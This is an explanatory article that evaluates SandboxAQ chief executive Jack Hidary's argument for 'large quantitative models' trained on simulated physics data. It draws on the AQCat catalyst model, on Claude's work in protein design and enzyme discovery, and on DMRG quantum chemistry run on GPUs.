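# Jack Hidary's case for large quantitative models over language models in science

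## What Hidary means by a large quantitative model

Jack Hidary is the chief executive of SandboxAQ, a company in Palo Alto, California, that sells AI software for chemistry, drug discovery, navigation and computer security. He argues that the most valuable AI will learn from numbers rather than text, especially numbers that computers produce by solving the equations of physics and chemistry. He calls a system trained on such numbers a large quantitative model, or LQM. The name echoes "large language model" (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude.

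Hidary came to AI through neuroscience, applying early neural networks to brain images as a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, according to The CEO Magazine. He later led AI and quantum teams at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and wrote a textbook, *Quantum Computing: An Applied Approach*, according to his World Economic Forum profile. Alphabet spun the group out as SandboxAQ in 2022, with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt as chairman.

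The term LQM is newer than SandboxAQ. When SandboxAQ (2024) announced two agreements with the US Army in July, it credited the work to a "Quantitative AI platform". By 16 September, in *After ChatGPT, what's the next evolution of AI?*, an article for the British trade body techUK, Hidary (2024) wrote that the Army used LQMs. On 10 October, according to Ray Data Co's *How Quantum & AI Will Shape the World's Future* (2024), he used the term on the podcast of Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation. The Quantum Insider's *SandboxAQ's Jack Hidary Discusses The Life-Saving Potential of AI & QC* quotes his most concise definition, from that episode, that LQMs "are about starting with equations to generate data".

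### From an equation to a trained network

A language model learns from text. Engineers cut web pages, books and computer code into short pieces, show the network a run of them and have it predict the next one. After each wrong prediction, they adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters, slightly to improve its predictions. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. In the first stage, nobody has to supply the right answer, because the next piece is already in the text. Chemistry has no such ready supply of answers. If nobody has ever made a molecule, no text records how tightly it binds to a protein, so somebody has to measure or compute it.

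The calculation starts from the Schrödinger equation, Ĥψ = Eψ. Here Ĥ stands for the motion of the electrons and the electrical forces among electrons and nuclei, ψ (the wavefunction) describes where the electrons are likely to be, and E is the energy. Chemists fix the nuclei in one arrangement, solve for the lowest E, then move the nuclei and solve again. Repeating this maps out an energy landscape whose valleys are stable structures. The slope at any point gives the force on each atom. The drop in energy when a molecule settles on a surface is the binding energy, and the height of the pass between two valleys largely governs how fast a reaction goes.

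ψ depends on three coordinates for every electron. A crude table of it, with ten points along each coordinate, needs 10³ᴺ entries for N electrons, or 10³⁰ for water, which has ten electrons. Density functional theory (DFT) avoids this problem. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the lowest energy depends only on the density of electrons at each point in space, and the density has three coordinates however many electrons there are. But their proof does not give the formula for calculating the energy from the density. One part of that formula, the exchange-correlation energy, has no known exact form that is usable in practice, so chemists choose among many approximations, and much of DFT's error comes from that choice. DFT is also still slow, because in the usual implementations doubling the number of atoms multiplies the computation by about eight. SandboxAQ's *What Are Machine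 Learning Interatomic Potentials (MLIPs)?* explains that the amount of computation limits DFT in practice to fairly simple reactions on idealised surfaces of one or two elements.

SandboxAQ gets around the slow calculation by running it many times in advance and training a neural network to imitate it. In ITPro's *Why SandboxAQ thinks large quantitative models have immense enterprise potential*, Stefan Leichenauer, the company's vice-president of engineering, described generating data from equations, training a neural network on the data, and continuing to use conventional high-performance computing to check the network. In more detail, the developer runs the equations on many members of a chosen family of systems and trains the network to predict each result from its input. The developer then compares the network's answers with calculations left out of its training before applying it to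 new cases. Engineers call such a network a surrogate model because it stands in for the slow calculation.

### The recipe at work in AQCat

AQCat, SandboxAQ's model for catalysts, is the best place to watch this happen, because its makers published the details. Allam, Wander and Singh (2025), in *AQCat25*, chose as their family small molecules sitting on the surfaces of solid catalysts. The quantity of interest is the adsorption energy:

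E(adsorption) = E(surface with molecule) − E(bare surface) − E(molecule alone)

The molecule must bind strongly enough to stay until it reacts, but not so strongly that it clogs the surface. They took the surfaces from stable or nearly stable compounds of at most three elements in the Materials Project, a public database of crystals. They also added lithium, barium, lanthanum, cerium, magnesium and fluorine, which are missing from Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20), a large Meta dataset used to train many catalyst models.

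In its calculations, the team used spin polarisation for systems containing any of twelve elements, including iron, cobalt and nickel. This treats electrons of opposite spin separately, which allows the calculation to capture magnetism. Most runs were relaxations, which compute the force on each atom, move the atoms along those forces, and repeat until the largest force is nearly zero or 800 steps have passed. A model trained only on structures with small forces would fail on those with large ones, so the team also heated some systems to 900 kelvin, displaced atoms at random in others, and placed mid-reaction molecules on new surfaces. SandboxAQ's *How AQCat Models Magnetic Catalysts Other Tools Get Wrong* (2026) reports that the calculations took more than 400,000 GPU hours on ordinary NVIDIA AI hardware.

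The dataset contains 13.5 million calculations across 47,000 catalyst systems. The larger number somewhat overstates the dataset's variety, because there are nearly 300 calculations per system, many of them successive frames of one relaxation in which the atoms have barely moved. Allam and colleagues found that when they had few surfaces, training on a sample of the frames gave better force predictions than training on all of them. For future datasets, they recommend computing 40 to 80 frames per relaxation and using one molecule per surface instead of the four they had used, to cover more materials for the same money.

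They used EquiformerV2, an existing network design with 31 million parameters. After further training on AQCat25, a version already trained on OC20 did much better on the new data but much worse on OC20, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They fixed this by training on AQCat25 and 20 million OC20 examples together, and by giving the network two yes-or-no labels with each structure, one for whether the calculation included spin and one for whether it used the coarser OC20 settings.

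The team tested the models on molecules and crystal structures held out of training. They also ran a screening test closer to real use. For 109 pairs of molecule and surface, they started the molecule from 50 positions, relaxed each with DFT and again with the model, and compared the lowest energies. The errors below are average absolute errors.

| Training data | Energy error on AQCat25 (meV) | Force error on AQCat25 (meV/Å) | Energy error on OC20 sample (meV) | Screening: within 0.1 eV of DFT |
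|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC20 only | 1,268 | 98.6 | 301 | 48.2% |
| OC20, then AQCat25 | 376 | 18.5 | 440 | about 64% |
| Both together, with labels | 349 | 17.0 | 290 | 69.9% |

An average error of 349 meV is about 8 kilocalories per mole, while chemists reserve the phrase "chemical accuracy" for errors of about 1. But a few very bad cases inflate that average, notably surfaces made entirely of non-metals, which change shape easily and matter little for catalysis. The screening test is a fairer guide. Its average error was 0.12 eV, or just under 3 kilocalories per mole, and about three cases in ten missed the DFT answer by more than 0.1 eV. Of the 109 surfaces, 76 were alloys of metals, the type on which these models do best. That accuracy seems good enough to rank candidates and discard the hopeless ones, which is what SandboxAQ recommends it for, but it is some way short of the "DFT-grade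 accuracy" in the company's description.

The fall from 1,268 to 349 is also hard to interpret, because the OC20-only model had not been trained on the six new elements and received crystal dimensions computed with settings other than its own. Allam and colleagues warn against treating its score as a measure of the model's ability. In the screening test, they left out the new elements for that model, so the 48.2% and the 69.9% come from slightly different sets of systems, although SandboxAQ's 2026 article presents them as one test.

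A chemist asks in plain language, through Claude, for the binding energy of nitrogen on an iron surface. The software builds the surface, tries the molecule in many positions, relaxes each with the network and returns the most stable one. SandboxAQ says this runs up to 20,000 times faster than DFT, but its *Introducing our AQCat25-EV2 Models for AI-Accelerated Catalysis Discovery* (2025) gives the same figure for AI models trained on DFT in general. AQCat adds the ability to account for magnetism.

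### Errors that training passes on

Every score in the table measures distance from DFT, and DFT is itself an approximation. The error that matters to a chemist has two parts:

model − experiment = (model − DFT) + (DFT − experiment)

More training data of the same kind, or a bigger network, can shrink only the first bracket. The second passes straight into the model.

Magnetism is the clearest example. Spin-polarised calculations take considerably more computation, so the large catalyst datasets mostly leave spin out. A network trained on those datasets learns how iron would behave if it were not magnetic. That makes it a poor guide to ammonia synthesis, which relies on iron catalysts, and to the Fischer-Tropsch process for making fuels, which uses iron and cobalt. A better network could not have fixed this, so SandboxAQ had to run new calculations.

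The new calculations have limits as well. AQCat25 uses a single approximation, RPBE, for the exchange-correlation energy. Its developers acknowledge that more exact settings exist, but they chose to spend a fixed budget on a wider range of materials. Where RPBE describes a bond inaccurately, a model that reproduces RPBE perfectly will be off by the same amount, even though it runs 20,000 times faster. This problem extends beyond SandboxAQ. *Roadmap for transforming heterogeneous catalysis with artificial intelligence* (Xin and Kulik, 2026) lists the persistent gap between computed predictions and experiments among the field's fundamental barriers.

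### Three definitions in circulation

AQCat fits the definition Hidary gave Diamandis, but many other products that SandboxAQ sells as large quantitative models do not, because Hidary and his company use the term in at least three senses.

In the narrowest sense, an LQM learns from data generated by solving equations. SiliconANGLE (2024) and SandboxAQ's *Large Quantitative Models vs. Large Language Models* (2025) both use the term this way. A looser sense allows any numerical training data. Fortune's *The $5.6 billion Google AI spinoff that invents new products* (2025) describes LQMs as models "trained on numerical data", and two days before the Diamandis episode SandboxAQ (2024) had announced LQMs that predict battery life from more than 4 million hours of laboratory measurements by the battery company NOVONIX, which were not generated by equations. The widest sense depends only on a system's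 output. The National (2024), after interviewing Hidary in Dubai, described systems that analyse, process and generate quantitative data instead of language. The diagram on the company's home page, SandboxAQ's *Use Claude to Access Our Large Quantitative Models (LQMs)*, goes further by listing plain simulations under "LQM Modules", though a simulation need not involve any learning.

All three senses were in use within a few weeks in the autumn of 2024, so the dates do not support the idea that the meaning drifted as the company grew. Hidary's techUK article mixes the first two, with "physics-based data" for chemistry and "financial and other data" for banks.

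A finance example shows how the definitions differ. To estimate how badly a portfolio might do in a rare crash, Hidary proposes making "300 to 500 million versions of that portfolio" with slight changes and looking at the extreme losses, according to SandboxAQ's *Quantitative Finance AI*. The usual tool, Monte Carlo simulation, draws random market scenarios, and its sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Going from 10,000 draws to 400 million would therefore cut that error by a factor of 200, and a fast surrogate for a slow pricing calculation might make that many draws practical. (Hidary's versions vary the holdings while Monte Carlo draws vary the market, a difference the article doesn't mention.) But finance has no equivalent of the Schrödinger equation. Analysts choose the formulas, and the relationships between assets change in a crisis, as the article acknowledges.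 If the formula is wrong, running it 400 million times gives a very precise but wrong answer. A portfolio model trained on such runs meets the equation definition only if a bank's assumptions count as equations in the way that the laws of physics do. It easily meets the two looser definitions.

AQNav, SandboxAQ's backup for GPS, finds an aircraft's position by matching magnetic sensor readings to the pattern of the Earth's field. Hidary correctly told The CEO Magazine that this is "not a model you could write a poem with". The fine pattern under a flight path depends on the local rock, and people learn it by surveying. Because AQNav works out a position from measurements, it is not an LQM by the equation definition.

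Protein-structure predictors are harder to classify. SandboxAQ has worked with OpenFold, an open counterpart of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, according to theCUBE's introduction to an interview with Hidary. Such systems learn mainly from structures determined by experiment, together with protein sequences, which are long strings of letters. They output coordinates in space. AlphaFold, probably the most celebrated scientific AI of the past decade, therefore fails Hidary's own definition, partly meets the one based on numerical data, and fully qualifies only if models are judged by their output.

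An LQM can use a transformer, the network design behind LLMs, so architecture does not separate the two. The classification of a transformer trained on molecules depends on its training. Chemists often write molecules as strings of characters, and a transformer that learns to continue such strings is a language model in all but subject matter. A transformer trained to return a binding strength is an LQM in the widest sense, and one trained on atoms and DFT energies satisfies all three definitions. AQCat is an example of the last kind, since the network inside it, EquiformerV2, is a transformer. Before AQCat, Best of AI's *Beyond LLMs* had described SandboxAQ as planning to work "without relying on transformers".

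Only the equation definition has much content, since the output definition would include a credit score. But the equation definition excludes the battery, navigation and protein-folding models, so when SandboxAQ reports a success for "LQMs", a reader has reason to ask first where the numbers came from.

### A new class or a new label

Even in the narrow sense, LQMs existed before the term did. Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello published a neural network trained on DFT energies in 2007, and chemists call the models that developed from it machine-learned interatomic potentials. By February 2026 the field was established enough for Loveday, Kaźmierczak and López (2026) to review one branch of it in *Challenges and Opportunities of Pretrained Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials in Heterogeneous Catalysis*. SandboxAQ's scientists also use the older term. Allam and colleagues present AQCat25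 as a contribution to interatomic potentials, and the company's explainer on these potentials uses AQCat25 as its worked example but never mentions LQMs. SandboxAQ's catalogue, *Our Large Quantitative Models*, lists AQCat as an LQM and describes it in the first line as a machine learning interatomic potential.

"Large" is also an exaggeration. AQCat has 31 million parameters, while language models commonly have billions. Its dataset is small compared with Meta's Open Catalyst collections, which together hold nearly 300 million calculations.

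NVIDIA, an investor in SandboxAQ, uses the same method to build what it calls "surrogate models" or "AI physics", all of which are LQMs by Hidary's definition. NVIDIA's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics* introduced Apollo, a family of open models for simulating airflow, electromagnetism, weather, plasma and structural stress. The software firm Cadence ran thousands of detailed simulations of a whole aircraft and trained a model on the results, so that engineers could see the effect of a change in real time. Northrop Grumman and Luminary Cloud did much the same for spacecraft nozzles. Like SandboxAQ's models, these are trained on simulation data, but the equations describe fluids rather than electrons.

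SandboxAQ's best answer is about the whole system, not the network. In *Quantitative AI* (2025), the company says an LQM is more than a numerical counterpart to an LLM. It describes a "data flywheel" in which equations, sensors and AI agents supply data, the data improve the model, and the better model helps produce better data. Leichenauer explained why this matters in ITPro's *What are large quantitative models (LQMs)?*. He said an AI system is unreliable outside what it has learned, and innovation means going beyond that. Equations still hold there, so when a chemist wants to explore an area the model hasn't learned, the developer can use them to compute new examples and retrain the model.

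This is a real advantage, as AQCat shows. Existing models failed on magnetic metals, so SandboxAQ computed the missing data. The approach is less novel, since researchers who build interatomic potentials already use such loops and call them active learning. The argument also assumes too much about the equations, which Leichenauer called "always valid and correct in every circumstance". That is nearly true of the Schrödinger equation, at least for ordinary chemistry, but AQCat learned from DFT with the RPBE approximation, which is not correct in every circumstance.

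The same 2025 article credits LQMs with "built-in compatibility" with the physical world's deterministic principles. AQCat has some of this, because its network design guarantees that rotating a structure doesn't change the predicted energy. But physics also requires the force on an atom to equal the downhill slope of the energy, and AQCat predicts forces and energies through separate outputs, with nothing to make them agree. Other groups do build that rule into their models. *Insights into CO dimerization at electrified Cu interfaces from large-scale machine learning* (2025), for example, describes an energy-conserving model trained for catalysts in contact with liquids. It also lists AQCat among the largest catalyst datasets for training interatomic potentials, which is probably the strongest outside support for what SandboxAQ has built here, though it supports the data rather than the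 model.

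## Why Hidary says language models are not enough for science

Hidary doesn't dismiss language models. He assigns them marketing, customer service and document drafting, and reserves new molecules and materials for LQMs. He and his colleagues have argued for that split across several interviews and articles. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. The answers to problems such as new drugs and better batteries are not in existing text. Leichenauer told ITPro that you could read the whole internet without finding them. Hidary, in a Fox Business interview quoted in the same article, objected to designing molecules with "a model trained on Reddit and cat pictures".
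2. Equations are a better source of training data than text. SandboxAQ's *Expanding Language Models into the Physical World* (2026) contrasts simulated data, which follow the laws of molecular behaviour, with "statistical patterns extracted from the literature".
3. Equations can supply almost unlimited data, while text may run out. In his techUK article, Hidary cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that language models could exhaust their training data by 2028. He called the supply of simulated chemistry data "near infinite".
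4. Most economic value lies in quantitative work, so LQMs will matter more than LLMs. Hidary expects demand "bigger than the chat bot", according to Brady (2025), in *This $5.6 billion Google AI spinoff invents new products from numerical data*.

### What a language model can do with tools

Probably no text explains how to make the next battery, but a language model with access to a computer can use more than the text it was trained on. It can write a simulation, run it and read the result.

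A language model can also work on raw measurements. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's instrument files and a two-sentence prompt. One file was in an undocumented format. Claude worked out the encoding, checked its reading by reproducing the instrument's own totals for all 2,664 scans, and put the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. This was one routine sample, so it is little evidence of reliability, but the task was entirely numerical.

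Language models have made the most progress on problems that a computer can settle. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), the physicist turned science writer Matt von Hippel describes challenging AI companies to solve a problem from his old field that had a known method but was hard because it took so much computation. A month later, Claude computed a "nine-loop amplitude" in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. An amplitude gives the probabilities of what comes out of a particle collision, and physicists build it up from successive corrections, called loops, that get rapidly harder to calculate. OpenAI's computer-checked proof on quantum Yang–Mills theory, also from 2026, needed no laboratory either.

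These results concern equations, which are supposed to be the LQM's domain, but people still had to choose the problem. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) writes in *Claude-shaped science* that many of these links were correct but unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

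Biology is a harder test because the facts come from nature. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find new kinds of reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review.

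An agent made the main find on a side path, while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It noticed a repeating pattern, counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Biologists usually search such databases with programs that look for features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these programs miss anything unusual outside those features. So no paper contained the clue, though it was in DNA that people had already sequenced. Learning more required laboratory work, in which Anthropic's scientists showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

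No database covers molecules that don't exist yet. Anthropic's protein experiment is the most informative test of how language models handle them. The company asked two Claude models to design small proteins that bind to 15 target proteins. Claude chose where on each target the protein should attach, generated candidates with publicly available protein-design models, improved them over several rounds and picked the most promising. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. The hit rate was 27%, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical. The comparison is loose because the typical figure comes from a public collection with other targets and budgets. On a target called RBX1, for which Adaptyv Bio had run a public competition, one Claude model had a hit rate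 of 40%, compared with 3.7% for the human entrants.

Claude did this with specialist models, which produced the structures, rather than from its reading alone. When it worked on targets one at a time, it had up to 2,500 hours on high-end NVIDIA chips for each. Anthropic did not run the same specialist models under a simple script or give a human expert the same computing budget, so we don't know how much Claude contributed to the success. The laboratories also could not confirm that any of 90 designs for one target, maltose-binding protein, bound to it.

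Researchers also keep building specialist models. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, describes one called DISCO, which designs an enzyme's sequence and three-dimensional structure together. There would be little reason to build DISCO if language models could already do this by themselves.

Hidary's premise holds up best as a point about computing time. A language model can set up and run a DFT calculation, but the calculation still takes as long as any other DFT run. AQCat's training calculations averaged about 8.5 GPU hours per catalyst system. A chemist who wants a dozen binding energies may as well have a language model run DFT. A million would take 8.5 million GPU hours at that rate, so the chemist would need a surrogate model.

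### Where the equations run out

Computed data have advantages over the literature. The developer chooses which examples to compute, uses the same method for all of them, and keeps the failures, which chemists seldom publish. But the term "equations" covers methods that differ widely in accuracy. Near-exact solutions of the Schrödinger equation are feasible only for small systems, and errors in DFT carry over to models such as AQCat.

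For drugs, SandboxAQ also uses molecular dynamics, which moves atoms step by step under Newton's laws, and free energy perturbation, which estimates how much better one molecule binds than another by gradually turning the first into the second inside a simulation. The formula behind each small step is

ΔG = −kT ln⟨exp(−(U_B − U_A)/kT)⟩_A

Here ΔG is the change in free energy when molecule A is turned into molecule B, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, and U_A and U_B are the energies of the same arrangement of atoms with A or B in place. The angle brackets mean an average over many snapshots of a simulation of A. The chemist does the calculation once in the protein and once in water, and the difference between the two results gives the relative binding strength of A and B.

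The formula is exact, but its inputs are not. The energies usually come from simplified formulas with constants fitted to experiments or to quantum calculations. The average also leaves out any important shape of the protein that the simulation never reaches. Running more simulations fixes that omission but not the errors in the energies.

Toxicity is harder to predict because there is no equation to compute it from. Quantum mechanics governs a liver in principle, but a single liver cell has about 100 trillion atoms, too many to simulate. A drug can also do harm after the liver has turned it into another compound, or only in patients whose immune systems react to it. Toxicologists use equations for how a drug spreads through the body and breaks down, but they must measure many of the constants.

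Hidary's techUK article lists toxicity among the traits that LQMs simulate, but SandboxAQ's plans are more modest. In May, SandboxAQ (2026) announced AQCell, a future model of how living cells respond to drug candidates, meant to flag potential liver toxicity. Such a model almost certainly has to learn from experiments on cells, and cells in a dish lack an immune system. In the same announcement, SandboxAQ describes LQMs as trained on "real-world lab data and scientific equations", which is closer to what drug discovery needs than equations alone. But SandboxAQ also says it can still make progress through simulation where experimental data don't exist, which is often true for catalysts but not for whole-body toxicity.

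### Will text run out first?

In June 2024, Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable public text written by people. It expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. It is now December 2026, which is within that range, but language models don't seem short of training data, judging by this year's results in physics and biology.

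Epoch AI counted human-written text, and it named synthetic data as one way past the limit. Developers of language models now use a lot of synthetic data. They have models attempt programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, then train them on the successful attempts. Hidary was right that text is finite, but wrong to say that only LQMs escape the shortage. Developers of either type of model can make more data wherever a computer can produce or check the answer.

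The supply of chemistry data is "near infinite" only in the sense that there are more possible molecules than anyone could ever compute. Each label costs computing time, and its value falls as the dataset grows. The error of a trained network often follows a curve roughly like this:

error ≈ b + a·N^(−α)

N is the number of training examples, a and α depend on the network and the problem, and b is the error inherited from the calculation, which more data cannot reduce. If α is 0.3, halving the term that depends on N takes ten times as much data, and halving it again takes a hundred times the original amount. A developer with a large b should therefore put the next GPU hour toward a better method or a laboratory measurement, even though another million quick simulations would sound more impressive.

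### "No Hallucinations"

In a diagram on its home page, SandboxAQ promises "No Hallucinations" from LQMs. Hallucination usually means that a language model produces false statements as fluently as true ones, for example a made-up reference. A model that outputs only an energy has real advantages here. It can't produce a made-up reference, it usually gives the same answer to the same input, and a chemist can measure its average error against DFT.

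But a model like AQCat returns a number for any structure, including one unlike anything in its training data, and a wrong number looks no different from a right one. AQCat's misses in its screening test show the problem on a small scale. SandboxAQ routinely checks its networks against conventional computing, which suggests that the networks can produce false results, but Leichenauer told ITPro that conventional computing isn't reliable for some problems either.

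Screening makes this worse, because the chemist keeps the candidates with the best scores, and some of those score well only because the model is wrong about them. Suppose a million candidates all bind equally strongly, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average size of 0.12 eV, the average error AQCat had in its screening test. The top candidate would then appear to bind about 0.7 eV more strongly than it does. Real candidates differ in how strongly they bind, which makes the effect smaller, but anyone who screens a large library should still expect the top candidates to bind somewhat less strongly than predicted, and recompute them with DFT.

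Hidary has also made a more careful claim. According to SandboxAQ's (2026) summary of his March interview with Bloomberg, people can test a physical model's outputs against reality, so they are less tolerant of hallucinations. That is a good reason to expect users to catch errors, but the models may still make them.

### What the $50 trillion counts

In its May announcement, SandboxAQ puts the "quantitative economy" at more than $50 trillion, spanning biopharma, financial services, energy and advanced materials. The company gives no source for the figure and doesn't say whether it measures sales, output or something else. World output is a little over $110 trillion a year, so if the figure measures output, it would be more than two-fifths of the total. If it measures sales, it would count some value several times, for instance when an oil company sells to a chemical maker that sells to a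 drug company.

The $50 trillion figure measures the size of the industries that might buy LQMs, not what LQMs would add to them. Suppose, for illustration, that these industries spend 2% of the $50 trillion on research that LQMs could help with, and that LQMs save a tenth of that spending. The saving would be $100 billion a year, which would still be an excellent market for SandboxAQ but is 500 times smaller than $50 trillion.

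The figure also can't show that LQMs will matter more than LLMs, because the same industries buy language models. Banks and drug companies employ many people to write reports, contracts and software. Their scientists use language models too, and Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with Claude. A fair comparison would estimate how much each kind of model adds within one industry, and Hidary hasn't made one.

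Hidary has the support of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning. According to SandboxAQ's home page, LeCun expects quantitative AI to "define work in large sectors of the economy". He is an investor in the company, so his opinion is not independent.

### Asking Claude for a number

Hidary's best reply to these objections is that the two kinds of model complement each other. His company has offered them together since May 2026. On its home page, the company calls LLMs "the interface" and says that "the real world answer must come from a real world model".

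Claude connects to SandboxAQ's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a language model to call outside software. Claude picks the right tool and turns the chemist's question into a structured request that names the molecule and the surface. AQCat runs the calculation as a separate job. Claude can check whether the job has finished, fetch the result and explain it in plain English.

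In May, chemists had to join a waiting list for the connector. On 19 August, SandboxAQ (2026) announced that it was generally available in Claude Science, Anthropic's app for researchers. The connector's directory entry, Anthropic's *SandboxAQ*, now also lists four tools for predicting drug potency, but not AQCell. In the entry, Anthropic warns that it cannot verify that developers' tools "will work as intended".

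The link supports Hidary on one important point, since the binding energy comes from AQCat rather than Claude's memory of chemistry papers, as a sensible chemist would want. But the link also brings back the problem that "No Hallucinations" was supposed to rule out, because Claude may pick the wrong surface or overstate what a correct number means. In the chemical analysis, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared from a spectrum, but its own check found that only two had.

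But language models are now more than an interface. In the protein experiment, Claude made most of the decisions that a specialist would otherwise have made over several weeks. Language models also improve quantitative models. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that in under four weeks, Claude made more than 30 open models for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times faster on average. The scientists in Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* praised many of the app's features but found that its reasoning needed work.

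Adaptyv Bio describes a division of labour that fits the evidence better than Hidary's. General models plan the work, specialist models make the predictions and automated laboratories measure the results. Adaptyv Bio sells laboratory testing, so it has an interest in the last part, but the enzyme and protein results both support it. In this arrangement the LQM is essential for some questions but replaceable. SandboxAQ lets other language models connect to its tools, and Claude can also call a competitor's catalyst model or run DFT itself. SandboxAQ is already adapting to this role. According to its *LQM's for Material Discovery*, the company plans a faster version of AQCat, designed to complete a more complex calculation, that of the barrier to a reaction, within a language model's time limit for a response.

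## Solving quantum equations on AI chips before quantum computers are ready

AQCat inherits the errors of DFT, so a more accurate LQM for catalysts needs training data from more accurate solutions of the Schrödinger equation. Quantum computers may supply those solutions one day. Meanwhile, SandboxAQ works with NVIDIA and academic chemists to compute them on the chips that AI companies use to train language models.

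### Quantum theory without a quantum computer

Quantum mechanics describes how electrons behave, and chemists have solved its equations approximately on ordinary computers since the 1950s. A quantum computer, by contrast, stores information in qubits, which themselves follow the rules of quantum mechanics and can be in a combination of 0 and 1. SandboxAQ's LQMs use quantum mechanics but don't need a quantum computer.

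Press coverage of Hidary's October 2024 conversation with Diamandis blurs the distinction between quantum equations and quantum computers. The Quantum Insider quotes Hidary talking only about equations ("we take the quantum equations, we run those"), but its own text credits "the power of quantum computing". Ray Data Co summarises the same episode more accurately, saying that SandboxAQ's founding insight was that modern computers could solve quantum equations at production scale. A year later, *The Next Wave Of AI for the real world* (2025), a guest post in The Quantum Insider, stated explicitly that LQMs run on GPUs, the graphics chips now used for AI.

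In December 2023, SandboxAQ gave its reason for not waiting for quantum computers. The company wrote in *Quantum Algorithms Meet AI Chips* that they could simulate molecules directly, but that getting there would take "many more years, or even decades, of research".

Forecasts have varied widely since then. In January 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said practical uses were at least 15 years away, and shares in quantum-computing companies fell by double-digit percentages (Fortune, 2025). Huang later backed away from the remark. Leichenauer told ITPro that quantum computers able to model molecules were probably closer to five years away, or around 2030. He argued that simulating quantum physics is one of the easier jobs for such a machine.

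Quantum devices can already do some things that the best supercomputers can't, according to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025). Harvard researchers told Powell (2026), in *Building useful quantum computers ‘in our direct line of sight’*, that the technology may be developing faster than expected. In chemistry, though, quantum hardware has only recently managed basic systems, as Legeza, Menczer and colleagues (2026) note in *Hunting for quantum advantage in electronic structure calculations*. Under any of these forecasts, it makes sense not to wait for quantum computers, since even five years is a long time to go without better data.

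### Compressing a wavefunction

The standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon inside nitrogenase, the enzyme some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Most of FeMoco's electrons hardly take part in the chemistry, so chemists set them aside and work with an "active space", which in the usual model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. An orbital is a slot that can be empty, hold one electron with spin up or spin down, or hold one of each.

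The wavefunction needs a coefficient for every combination of these four states, which makes 4⁷⁶ coefficients, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Fixing the numbers of up and down electrons reduces this to about 4 × 10³⁵, still far more than any computer could store.

A tensor network replaces the list of coefficients with a recipe for working out any one of them. The simplest kind, a matrix product state, puts the orbitals in a row and gives each orbital four matrices, one for each state it can be in:

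c(i₁, i₂, …, i₇₆) = A₁(i₁) · A₂(i₂) · … · A₇₆(i₇₆)

To find a coefficient, the program picks the matrix that matches each orbital's state and multiplies all 76 together. The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the product is one number. The others have at most D rows and D columns, where D is the "bond dimension". The whole description needs at most about 76 × 4 × D² numbers. At D = 10,000 that is 3 × 10¹⁰ numbers, or about 240 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large server.

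The compression only works if the electrons are not too entangled. If the row of orbitals is cut in two and the state of the left half is only weakly correlated with the state of the right half, small matrices can represent the correlations between them. The entanglement entropy across the cut, which measures those correlations, can't exceed ln D, where D is the dimension of the matrices. An arbitrary state of 76 orbitals would need a D of about 8 × 10²² in the middle of the row, so the compression would save nothing.

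Distant parts of a molecule usually have little influence on each other, so the method works well for long chains. A compact metal cluster is harder because every atom is close to every other, but the orbitals still have to go in a single row. Programs first reorder the orbitals to put strongly entangled ones side by side.

The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) finds the matrices that give the lowest energy. It starts from a rough guess and adjusts the matrices of one orbital, or two neighbouring ones, to make the energy as low as possible while holding the rest fixed. It then drops the least important part of the result to keep D within its limit, and moves on to the next orbital. One pass along the row is a sweep, and the program sweeps back and forth until the energy stops falling. No approximate wavefunction can have an energy below the model's true minimum, so each DMRG energy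 is an upper limit on that minimum. Chemists repeat the calculation with larger values of D and extrapolate to estimate the exact energy.

The computing time grows as D³N⁴, where N is the number of orbitals, so the calculation takes eight times as long if D doubles and sixteen times as long if N doubles. Nearly all of that time is spent multiplying large matrices. AI chips do this very well because it is also most of the work in training a neural network. As early as 2019, while still at Alphabet, Hidary and Leichenauer co-wrote two papers on running tensor networks with TensorFlow, Google's AI software.

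### What the GPUs achieved

For *Parallel implementation of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group method* (2024), Menczer, van Damme and colleagues ran DMRG on a single NVIDIA server with eight H100 GPUs. The team came from SandboxAQ, NVIDIA and several academic institutions. They timed the program on FeMoco and on the active site of cytochrome P450, a family of enzymes that break down many drugs in the liver. The server reached 246 teraFLOPS, or 246 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That was 80 times as fast as a version on 128 conventional processor cores and 2.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's previous generation of GPU server. Typical calculations that had taken many days now took a few hours.

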